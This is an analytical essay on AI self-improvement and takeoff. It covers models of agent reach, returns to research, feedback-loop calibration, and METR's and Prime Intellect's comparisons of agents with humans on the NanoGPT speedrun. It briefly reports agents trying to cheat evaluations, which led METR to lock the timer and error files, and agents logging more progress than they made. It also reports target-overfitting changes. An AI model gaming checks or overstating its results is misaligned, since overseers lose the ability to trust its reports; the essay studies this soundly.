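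How much an agent can improve also depends on who has already worked on the problem. If people have already found half of the improvements, the agent can still find half of what is left. But if a similar agent has already spent 0.22 units on the problem, a second run of the same size only reduces the share of improvements left to find from 56 to 51 percent. As Cunningham and Shetty put it, "You can't get two weeks labor by running an agent twice." They estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-optimized algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week (a month, in another passage) before needing a better model or scaffold.

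### Why agent effort has no constant returns

The law of motion adds all research into one running total, A^β. To connect the two models, Cunningham and Shetty assume that this total equals ln(1/remaining). Substituting the formula for the remaining improvements and rearranging gives:

A^β = r_H x_H − ln(h·e^(−r_A x_A) + 1 − h)

If only people do research, the second part is zero and A^β is proportional to spending. Each doubling of total spending then produces 1/β doublings of software, no matter how much people have already found. This constant return is an assumption about how discoveries translate into better software, and Cunningham and Shetty did not measure it.

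However long the agent runs, its part of the total can never exceed ln(1/(1−h)), which in the example is equivalent to 0.69 units of human research. The table shows r calculated from different stretches of the same agent run, with β set to one and no human research beforehand.

| Spending, in units | r calculated from the agent's progress | r calculated from people's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 to 0.11 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
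| 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.44 to 0.88 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

An experimenter could therefore get almost any value between zero and one by choosing when to stop. This problem remains even if the starting stock and the software level are known exactly, because the law of motion assumes that agent and human spending add up to a single research input, and they do not.

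The early part of the curve also isn't enough to determine the agent's reach. Suppose a second agent searches only 5.6 times as fast as people but can reach 90 percent of the improvements. Both agents start out finding improvements at the same rate. After 0.05 units of spending, the first has found 20 percent of the improvements and the second has found 22 percent, a difference too small to detect on a noisy benchmark. Yet the second agent can eventually contribute as much as 2.3 units of human research, more than three times the first agent's contribution.

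### From one generation to the next

To model several generations, Cunningham and Shetty order the improvements by difficulty and let the agent's reach grow. Each generation of agents finds every improvement within its reach, because companies keep spending on agents until the returns are low. The next generation's reach depends on the total number of improvements people and agents have found. Once there are enough for a useful agent, each further improvement extends the reach by a fixed amount, k. The density of improvements at the current reach h, written f(h), is the number of additional improvements an agent finds per small extension of its reach.

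If one generation's reach is greater than the last one's by a small amount, agents find f(h) times that amount in new improvements. These extend the next generation's reach by k × f(h) times the original amount. Without further human research, progress therefore sustains itself if:

k × f(h) > 1

If k × f(h) stays at 0.8, each extension of reach is 80 percent as large as the last, and all of them add up to five times the first. If it stays at 1.2, each extension is 20 percent larger than the last. In both cases, every generation of agents eventually exhausts the improvements within its reach, so a run within one generation would plateau whether or not progress across generations was speeding up.

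The condition gets stricter if people have already found some of the harder improvements. If they have found 40 percent of the improvements just beyond the agents' reach, extending that reach yields only 60 percent as many new ones, so k × f(h) must exceed 1.67. But in the model, agents can also reach improvements that people could never find, so progress need not end when agents match people.

Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in terms of task time horizon. A doubling of the horizon must make agents enough better at improving AI that the next generation's horizon more than doubles. A run with a frozen model can at best show how far that one model can get on a problem. Testing successive models on the same problem would show how much further each one gets, but not how much of the improvement came from research by earlier models rather than from people or larger training runs.

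### Is limited reach the real cause?

The apple-picking model predicts that a new model should mainly find things its predecessor couldn't, and there is some support for this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. The newer models gained more from solving harder tasks (h in the apple-picking model) than from efficiency (r_A).

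In the same experiment, scores on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath (a set of very difficult mathematics problems), kept rising far beyond the usual token limits. Evaluators who stopped at those limits would have mistaken a shortage of tokens for a limit on ability. Letting the models submit more than one answer also raised scores on every benchmark.

With a fixed model, progress can continue for a long time. *WybeCoder* (2026) tests agents that write computer programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, and finds no sign of a plateau as computing power increases by several orders of magnitude. How the work is organized makes a large difference. After only 22 calls to the model, a single agent working step by step reaches the point where starting a second attempt is a better use of computing power than continuing. A team of agents that share their progress reaches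 that point after 1,200 calls.

In other cases, agents stop improving because they perform worse in long runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the accuracy of five models usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell as the record of their work grew. The agents began to fail tasks they had solved in shorter runs. A fresh start could fix this kind of plateau, but a plateau caused by limited reach would require a better model or scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine should be less vulnerable to the effects of a long record because it starts each edit from the log of a single failed task.

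Self-improvement runs also raise the question of whether a better scaffold raises the level a frozen model can reach or only speeds up its search, which the apple-picking model doesn't address. The hyperagent experiments suggest it mostly speeds up the search, because the evolved agents were far ahead of the original after 50 iterations but had lost most of that lead by 200. The apple-picking model predicts this pattern for two agents with the same h and different r_A. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, however, letting the evaluators evolve took the search past the point where it had stalled with fixed ones, so the language model alone does not determine where a run plateaus.

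The sharp boundary at h is also unrealistic. Improvements probably get gradually harder for an agent to find. If the spending needed to find them is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, each doubling of the budget uncovers about the same number of new ones, so progress slows but doesn't stop. METR (2026) found roughly this pattern for newer models optimizing the NanoGPT speedrun, while older models soon stopped improving.

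The shape of a measured curve can depend on how the experiment is run. METR notes in its survey of capability measures that following one long run is different from doing separate runs with different budgets. An agent that expects to work for a week may begin with an ambitious plan and have little to show after a day. A curve taken from its run would make short budgets look worse than they are.

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge other simplifications in their model. Searchers can't focus on promising areas, and experiments never run short of computing power. Agents work only on their own, whereas real researchers also use AI to speed up their work. The model also omits the new opportunities that human discoveries create for agents. These effects, together with frequent new AI models and scaffolds, could make overall progress look smooth even if each agent soon reaches a plateau.

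Whatever the exact formula, if an agent can't find some improvements, or finds them extremely slowly, more spending on the same agent will not substitute for a better one. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 survey of the economics of self-improvement lists the apple-picking model among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. That seems too strong, because the model's plateaus occur within one generation, and it allows acceleration across generations if improvements are dense enough.

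### Temporary growth spurts

Progress across several generations can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways AI progress could meet the condition for acceleration only temporarily.

One reason gains flatten within a run is that some tasks have a low ceiling. A kernel is a small program that performs basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, agents can make it at most twice as fast, however good they become. Other algorithms have become several orders of magnitude more efficient and may have much further to go. An agent's quick progress on an algorithm with a low ceiling is therefore a poor guide to AI research as a whole.

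The other cause is a component that AI does not help with. Suppose training requires two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two processes each account for half of the cost at first, and AI improves only the second. Doubling the second process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by 33 percent. The next three doublings raise it by 20, 11 and 6 percent. Overall efficiency can never more than double. As the second process's cost falls, the first process, which AI has not improved, comes to account for nearly all of the remaining cost.

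Agents are likely to help most where improvements are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in running trained models efficiently and in getting better results from them, for example through scaffolds, than in designing new network architectures. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents can easily find few improvements to the initial training of large models, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. Most self-improvement runs edit scaffolds, a task that particularly suits agents, so even a correct r for scaffolds could be too high for AI software as a whole.

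The same uncertainty affects the best recent evidence from inside an AI company. A small team studied Anthropic's internal records for 11 weeks for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

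Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) points out that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) emphasizes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This evidence is more relevant to r than any single run, because it covers several generations of models. But a doubling of speed could come from compounding feedback, a one-time addition of AI labor, or a burst of progress in the areas where AI helps most. METR's estimate does not show which of these occurred, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

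### The delay before a gain returns

A discovery helps AI research only after developers have tested it, used it to train a new model and put that model to work. The simplest takeoff model leaves out this delay and assumes that any improvement in software immediately enlarges the research workforce. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay, so that the speed of progress depends on how difficult research is now and how capable AI was some time ago. He sets the delay at half a year, which he considers plausible but has not measured.

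Burtsev describes the strength of feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / increase in difficulty

All three quantities refer to a small improvement in AI's research ability. The share of the improvement that survives is below one if, for example, a discovery fails when developers try it at a larger scale. If everything survives and research input is proportional to A, the reproduction number is λ/β, which is r. If only 80 percent survives, an r of 1.2 gives a reproduction number of 0.96, and each gain leads to a smaller one. Some gains from runs that edit scaffolds may not survive a change of model, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench scaffold helped some models much more than others.

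The delay limits how fast a gain can compound, but it does not change the threshold of one. However much research a company does, a small lead in capability can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and two cycles a year, the lead can grow by at most 44 percent a year. In Burtsev's notation, the limit on the growth rate is the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay.

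The delay has a large effect on a takeoff model. With r = 1.2, λ = 1 and a first doubling that would take 30 days without a delay, the simple equation gives about 9.4 doublings of software in six months and an infinite software level after 275 days. With a six-month delay, the AI systems available at the start do all the research for the first six months, and software doubles only 2.5 times in that period and 4.7 times in the first year. With any fixed delay, the software level no longer becomes infinite on a finite date, because progress in each cycle depends on AI that existed when the cycle began.

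A delay also makes compounding hard to recognize. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. More money, people or hardware can speed up research while the reproduction number stays below one, and a number just above one produces little visible acceleration at first. In one of his scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches one, yet feedback still brings human-level AI forward from 24 years away to 21. In another, the number is slightly above one for a limited period, which helps shorten the wait to 13 years, even though it falls below one well before AI reaches human level. He chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns, so the dates are not forecasts.

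Burtsev's reproduction number, like r in Davidson and Houlden's model, eventually falls below one as AI nears a ceiling. For Burtsev, that ceiling is the limit of the current approach, and a new architecture or training method can raise it and start another period of amplification. Progress could therefore alternate between fast and slow periods for many generations, and estimates of r would depend on when they were made.

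Scaffold edits take effect much sooner than changes to training. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours, and each working agent could edit its own code soon afterward. If scaffolds can considerably extend what an agent can do, a takeoff model should include this fast loop alongside the slower training loop. But if they mostly speed up the search, as the hyperagent results suggest, the fast loop soon runs out of improvements and the next large gain requires a new model.

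## Agents and human researchers compared on the same optimization problem

Self-improvement runs have no human baseline, because nobody knows what people would have achieved with the same money. A study METR published in July 2026 provides one. It compares AI agents with human volunteers on the same problem, making a small language model train faster, and measures both efforts in dollars. People needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent gain in speed, while the best agent gained about 1.5 percent for $10,000. These figures imply returns to research effort of roughly 1 for people and 0.4 for the agent, but both estimates depend heavily on what counts as research.

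### The NanoGPT speedrun

The problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its prediction error on a sample of web text falls to a fixed target. They may change the model's architecture, the training schedule, the low-level code, and the optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts the model's weights. By April 2026, 82 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half.

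Measuring output by training time avoids having to convert test scores into doublings. But training time and final error vary slightly between identical runs, so confirming a 1 percent gain takes many repetitions.

The contest is also close to real AI research. Its most important invention, an optimizer called Muon, was later used in training Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

### What people spent

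The contest documents every successful change but not how long it took. METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records and asked them about six of these. They recalled spending 142 hours on the six, including failed attempts. The improvements total 9.8 percent, so each percent took about 14 hours on average. The records varied widely. One took 5 hours and gained 1.3 percent, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3 percent.

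METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per percent. The estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low overall. One contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments that led to a short piece of code, for which the model estimated about 7 hours. METR therefore multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, the ratio of total reported hours to total estimated hours for the six records. Because there were so few records, the 95 percent interval for this correction is wide, from 1.07 to 2.62.

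The corrected total is about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour, a rate based on a junior AI researcher's salary. Over the first $50,000, each 1 percent reduction in training time cost about $200. Since record 19, in January 2025, each has taken about 16 hours, which METR rounds to $2,500. At that price, the remaining $200,000 would pay for 80 successive reductions of 1 percent, which would cut training time by 55 percent in total, close to the actual 57 percent.

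The estimate leaves out people who tried and never set a record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again. Any fruitless work in those months is missing from the estimate unless a contributor counted it toward a later success. METR finds it reassuring that 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90 percent of the speedup, but all 38 succeeded at least once.

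### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each. They started from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. The budget paid for both the model and its experiments, which ran on 32 H100 chips. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier trials, so METR moved the timer and the calculation of the final error into files the agents couldn't edit.

The starting point matters because a model's training data may include later records. In trials that began from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one. METR did not use those trials as evidence. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none identified any. But agents had already contributed to record 78, which probably left fewer improvements for other agents to find, as the apple-picking model predicts.

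For each model, METR calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers make equal progress. Agents tend to do better than people below this budget and worse above it. An agent whose returns never fell below people's would have no horizon.

In all six runs, the agent logged more progress than it had made. An agent that tries hundreds of variations, scores them with a noisy measure and keeps the best will appear to improve even if none of them works. For each logged improvement, METR reran the solution at least 40 times, and it found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent.

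Opus 4.8 had gained 1.3 percent when its spending reached the $3,300 horizon. The remaining $6,700 added about 0.2 percent, whereas people would have gained about 2.7 percent for the same money.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have merged about 70 percent of the ideas into the official code. Those ideas account for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected changes that fitted the target too closely, such as stopping as soon as the error reached it. Their favorite change was GPT-5.5's faster method of loading training data, which the agent found by timing the steps of its own runs. Most of the other changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models.

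METR also recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about what people would have to spend.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human cost makes the horizon of Opus 4.8 120 times as long. The agents improve quickly at first and then hardly at all, so a small change in the human rate can move the crossing point a long way. The range in the table is wide but not unreasonable. Given the uncertainty in the 1.58 correction alone, the human cost could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900, and it would be $10,000 if the same 16 hours cost $625 each.

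METR concludes that agents working alone have had a minimal effect on the speedrun so far. It did not test people working with AI, who might do better than either alone.

### Returns for people and for agents

METR's figures from these runs allow a rough estimate of returns to research effort, though METR does not calculate one. The elasticity of speed with respect to total research is the percentage gain in speed divided by the percentage increase in all research so far. For human researchers, $2,500 adds 1 percent to the $250,000 total and produces a 1 percent gain in speed, so the elasticity is about 1.

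For Opus 4.8, spending $10,000 added 4 percent to the total and produced a gain of about 1.5 percent, which gives an elasticity of about 0.4. If we count only the changes the maintainer would merge, the gain falls to 0.9 percent and the elasticity to about 0.2. For GPT-5.5, the corresponding elasticities are about 0.25 and 0.13.

The agent's elasticity is an average over a run in which returns fell sharply. Up to $3,300, the elasticity is about 1, the same as for people, because METR defines the horizon that way. Between $3,300 and $10,000 it is below 0.1, so the average depends on when the run stops.

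### A constant price for each percent

The human elasticity also depends on when it is measured. At record 19, people had spent only $50,000, so the $2,500 cost of a 1 percent gain was 5 percent of the total and the elasticity was 0.2. If a 1 percent gain still costs $2,500 when the total reaches $500,000, the elasticity will be 2. The value of 1 therefore describes the contest in April 2026, and a takeoff model could not use it as a constant r.

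METR also concludes that β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find, is about 0. With λ equal to one, the law of motion makes the cost of a 1 percent gain proportional to A^β. Training speed, A, roughly doubled between the three-minute and the 90-second records, while the cost per percent stayed about the same, so 2^β is about 1. Since r is λ/β, a β of 0 would make r infinite, and each further doubling of speed would cost no more than the last.

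METR calls this stability surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The two contributors plausibly explain that their tools and intuition improved with practice, which roughly offset the growing scarcity of ideas. Tools and intuition may not keep improving fast enough to do this.

The data are also too noisy to show that β is close to zero. The language model's effort estimates average 13 hours, with a standard deviation of 8 hours. If β were 0.5, the second half of the records since number 19 would have needed about 19 percent more effort per percent of improvement than the first half. With 32 records in each half, random variation gives that comparison a standard error of about 15 percent. The evidence is therefore compatible with a β of 0.5, which corresponds to an r of 2. Somewhat higher values are also possible, since the effort estimates may be wrong.

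The early records suggest the opposite. Between the first and second phases of the contest, the cost of a 1% speed gain rose from $200 to $2,500, while the typical speed rose almost sixfold. These figures give a β of about 1.4 and an r of about 0.7, but this β is too high. Early contestants mostly applied techniques that other people had already developed, so $200 is far below the true cost of those gains.

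### Research and computing left out of the total

The missing earlier research is substantial. In a separate April 2026 note, METR classified the 77 records set by then according to the source of their ideas. Together, those records had made training 31 times as fast, which is about five doublings of speed.

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from existing papers or software | 6.7-fold | 2.7 |
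| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold | 1.6 |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold | 0.7 |

Most of the five doublings thus depended on research outside the contest. In the July study, METR estimates that a 1 percent gain took about 2 hours when contestants imported an idea and about eight times as long when they invented one. Contestants invented the idea behind one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones, so the $2,500 price is more realistic than the early $200, though it still omits the cost of some outside research.

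It also omits informal thinking. One of the two contributors estimated spending about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, on top of the time for individual records, though METR describes this elsewhere in the study as several days. 500 hours spread over the contributor's 18 records is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two reported for the six records.

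Computing costs matter less for the human researchers. Each of the two contributors used a total of about $3,000 to $4,000 of computing. If the others spent at the same rate, all 82 records would have needed about $23,000, or 9 percent of the estimated labor cost. One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks much of this spending was wasted, because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and ran more experiments than they needed. A cheaper setup would not change the horizon much. People could match the full gain from Opus 4.8 for about $3,750, so its horizon can't exceed that amount, however little the run costs. The elasticity is much more sensitive to the cost of the run, as the table shows.

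| Assumption | People | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, mergeable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figures | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Human computing adds 9% to all human costs | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| All human work took twice as long | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Earlier outside research adds $750,000 to the total | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Experiments are 80% of the agent's cost and become four times cheaper | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

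The starting-stock problem appears again in the fourth row, where it moves the agent's elasticity from below one to above one. The comparison between people and agents is more reliable because it depends only on recent human costs and on how efficiently the agent ran its experiments, not on the size of the total stock. On METR's figures, people get about 2.7 times as much improvement as Opus 4.8 for $10,000.

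Counting only the cost of running the agents' language models would reverse the comparison. For Opus 4.8, that cost was probably between $1,000 and $3,000, which would give an elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8. But Opus 4.8 made its small gains by trying many variations, so experiments were an essential part of its research. People apparently spent more effort on each idea and far less on testing.

### Progress on one small model

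Even an accurate elasticity for the speedrun would describe only small models trained on a fixed set of data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, treats the contest as a record of how much better the field has become at training a model like GPT-2 since 2019. On this reading, the roughly 30-fold gain took seven years, or about 1.6-fold a year. The 1,650 hours are then far too small an input for the whole gain, because the contestants spent two years collecting and extending what the field had learned over those seven years.

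Gundlach also checks whether the gains come from better algorithms or from fuller use of the chips. Almost all of the reduction in training time matches a reduction in calculations, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. So training time has been a good measure of algorithmic progress until now, but it may become a worse one as start-up time and data loading take up a larger share of each run. GPT-5.5's faster data loading, the agent change that the maintainer liked best, could help much less in a months-long training run.

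By design, the contest excludes better training data, another important source of progress. Gundlach estimates that including it would raise the total gain to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, but the estimate relies on uncertain accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

The contest's gains were about as large on a medium-sized model as on the small one. But Gundlach warns that some may come from tricks that work only at a particular size, such as carefully tuned learning rates, and notes that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect all the gains to scale. Agents seem especially likely to find such tricks, given how much effort they spent tuning settings in METR's runs.

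### Karpathy's autoresearch

An agent can find much more to improve in a program that people have worked on less. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model's predictions improve. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements that together cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to reach the quality of GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

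That is about seven times the gain of Opus 4.8 in METR's study, but Opus 4.8 started from code that dozens of contestants had spent two years optimizing, and Karpathy's agent did not. People could have made the same progress for about $2,300 at the speedrun's early price of $200 per percent, or about $29,000 at the later price. Without knowing how optimized Karpathy's starting code was compared with the speedrun's, nobody can say how much human work the agent replaced or calculate its returns.

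The improvements were similar in kind to those in METR's runs. Cunningham and Shetty list adjustments to the optimizer's constants and even changes of random seed among them. Karpathy said the changes were real and that he had not found them himself, but that they were not yet novel research. The test on a larger model, which METR's runs lack, shows that the changes were not just fitted to one very short training run.

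### Newer models

Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that the best agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements, even with detailed hints. Two experiments from 2026 used a different track of the contest, in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings and are scored on the number of training steps needed to reach the target.

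The first study, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), describes how the AI company Prime Intellect let agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work for about two weeks. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. But people intervened about 100 times, and the agents built heavily on methods that human contestants were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required the agents to propose new ideas instead of combining existing ones, neither improved on the baseline.

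The second experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), gave agents no internet access. It covers 153 runs with 18 models. The runs started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, although the best human entry needed 2,600 by then. The table shows the best run for six of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record | Days |
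|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 needed 17 percent fewer steps than the baseline, twice the reduction that Opus 4.8 achieved. Part of this difference comes from Fable 5's longer run, but after 24 hours it had already saved 280 steps, compared with 110 for Opus 4.8. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so luck is unlikely to explain this gap, though it could easily explain the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5.

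Prime Intellect attributes the differences mainly to how the models run experiments, since almost all of them found similar ideas. Weaker models abandoned an approach after one bad result or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. Stronger ones repeated tests that had borderline results, returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed, and removed changes that no longer helped. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

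Fable 5 also kept making progress for more than a week, though at a falling rate. It raised efficiency by 0.13 doublings on the first day and by another 0.14 over the following 7.7 days. Its total running time doubled about three times in that second period, so the elasticity was about 0.05 doublings of efficiency per doubling of time. This figure would be higher if the total included research from before the run.

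These results can't be converted into expenditure horizons, because nobody has estimated how many hours people spent getting from 3,290 steps to 2,600. They also can't be combined with METR's dollar figures, because the track, the starting point and the measure of success all differ. Opus 4.8 cut steps by 8 percent here but gained only 1.5 percent in METR's study. Results vary in other setups too. Prime Intellect cites a benchmark on which agents working for about 2.7 days recovered less than 10 percent of the progress people had made in five months.

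METR's study did not include Fable 5 or Opus 5, so its horizons probably understate what agents can now do. To match people at a budget of $10,000, an agent would have to gain 4 percent from METR's starting point. If Fable 5 also doubled Opus 4.8's gain from that starting point, it would gain 3 percent, which would give an elasticity of about 0.75.

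## How an estimate from agents would enter a takeoff model

Suppose an experiment on agents gave a reliable r of 1.2. In the simplest takeoff model, that would be enough for acceleration, because doubling the software level doubles research effort. Richer models include a separate estimate of this link. In one calibration from September 2026, doubling the software level adds only about half a doubling of research effort, so an r of 1.2 would be well below the level needed for acceleration.

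### Three links in the feedback loop

The calibration comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who divide the feedback loop into three links. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves the software. If human labor and computing power stay fixed, AI progress accelerates by itself when:

r × research response × capability response > 1

The research response is the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI capability rises by one percent. The capability response is the percentage by which capability rises when software improves by one percent.

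The condition follows from the law of motion. A one percent rise in the software level A changes the speed of progress, dA/dt, by 1 − β percent directly. It also makes AI a better researcher, which adds λ × research response × capability response percent. Growth accelerates if the total exceeds one percent:

(1 − β) + λ × research response × capability response > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives the condition above, since r = λ/β. If doubling the software level exactly doubles research effort, the product of the two responses is one and the condition depends only on r.

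### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set r to one because software efficiency, staff and experiment compute all roughly tripled each year in the data they use. They take the capability response from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assuming that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in compute. The response is 6.5 when capability is defined as exp(ECI), so each doubling of software adds about 4.5 ECI points.

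They have almost no direct evidence on the research response, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × research response × 6.5 > 1

research response > 0.15

This means about 15 percent more research effort for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

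For a rough estimate of the actual response, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, or 0.087 in logarithmic units. The strength of the whole loop is then:

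1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

One doubling of software adds 4.5 ECI points, which raise research effort by 48 percent, or 0.56 doublings. If r is one, this extra effort produces another 0.56 doublings of software, which lead to 0.32 more, and so on. One doubling from an outside source therefore leads to about 2.3 doublings in total, including the first, before the effect dies out.

The fourfold figure is weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from engineers' reports in the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may not be the right distance. METR (2026) criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Engineers' productivity is also only part of research effort, which includes experiments.

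The table shows how much the result depends on these choices.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Published calibration | 0.56 |
| Productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labor, which is a third of research input | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 ECI points | 1.13 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

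The tenfold growth rate in the last row is one of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and it also covers improvements made after the initial training. Using it raises r to 2.1. So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration depends on both the survey and which estimate of software progress they use.

### Why the loop may be getting stronger

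An average over 16 points doesn't show whether the research response changed along the way, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

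OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The net effect on the feedback loop is unclear. The growth suggests that AI now contributes more to research, but it also means that research input is growing faster, which lowers r for any given rate of software progress. If running these models accounted for 5 percent of research spending, growth at that pace would reduce the calibrated r from 1 to about 0.7.

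The research response can also be estimated from spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the response equals γ, the weight on an AI researcher's capability, times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, a response of 0.15 would require spending at least half of the research budget on running AI researchers. If γ is at the low end, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. But γ is uncertain, and outsiders don't know the spending share.

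The calibration also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and data. In a version of the model that includes this revenue, the combined total of the software and economic loops must exceed one. With 0.56 from software, the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.44. Experiments on agents provide little evidence about the economic contribution, which depends on how much customers and investors pay for more capable AI.

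### Where a result from agents fits

A clean estimate of r from agents would replace the calibration's r of 1. An r of 1.2 would raise the strength of the loop from 0.56 to 0.68, and an r of about 1.8 would raise it to one. Using the elasticity of about 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 in METR's speedrun study would lower the strength to about 0.2.

This substitution assumes that human and AI research add up to a single total. Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption in the opposite direction when they use the history of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. The assumption fails for an agent with limited reach, as in the apple-picking model, so the r measured for that agent might not apply to its successor.

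Comparing different models on the same problem gives evidence about the research response instead. In Prime Intellect's optimizer experiments, Claude Fable 5 made 2.6 times as much progress in a day as Opus 4.8, measured in logarithmic units. If early progress is proportional to research effort and fewer than about six ECI points separate the two models, the research response is more than 15 percent per point.

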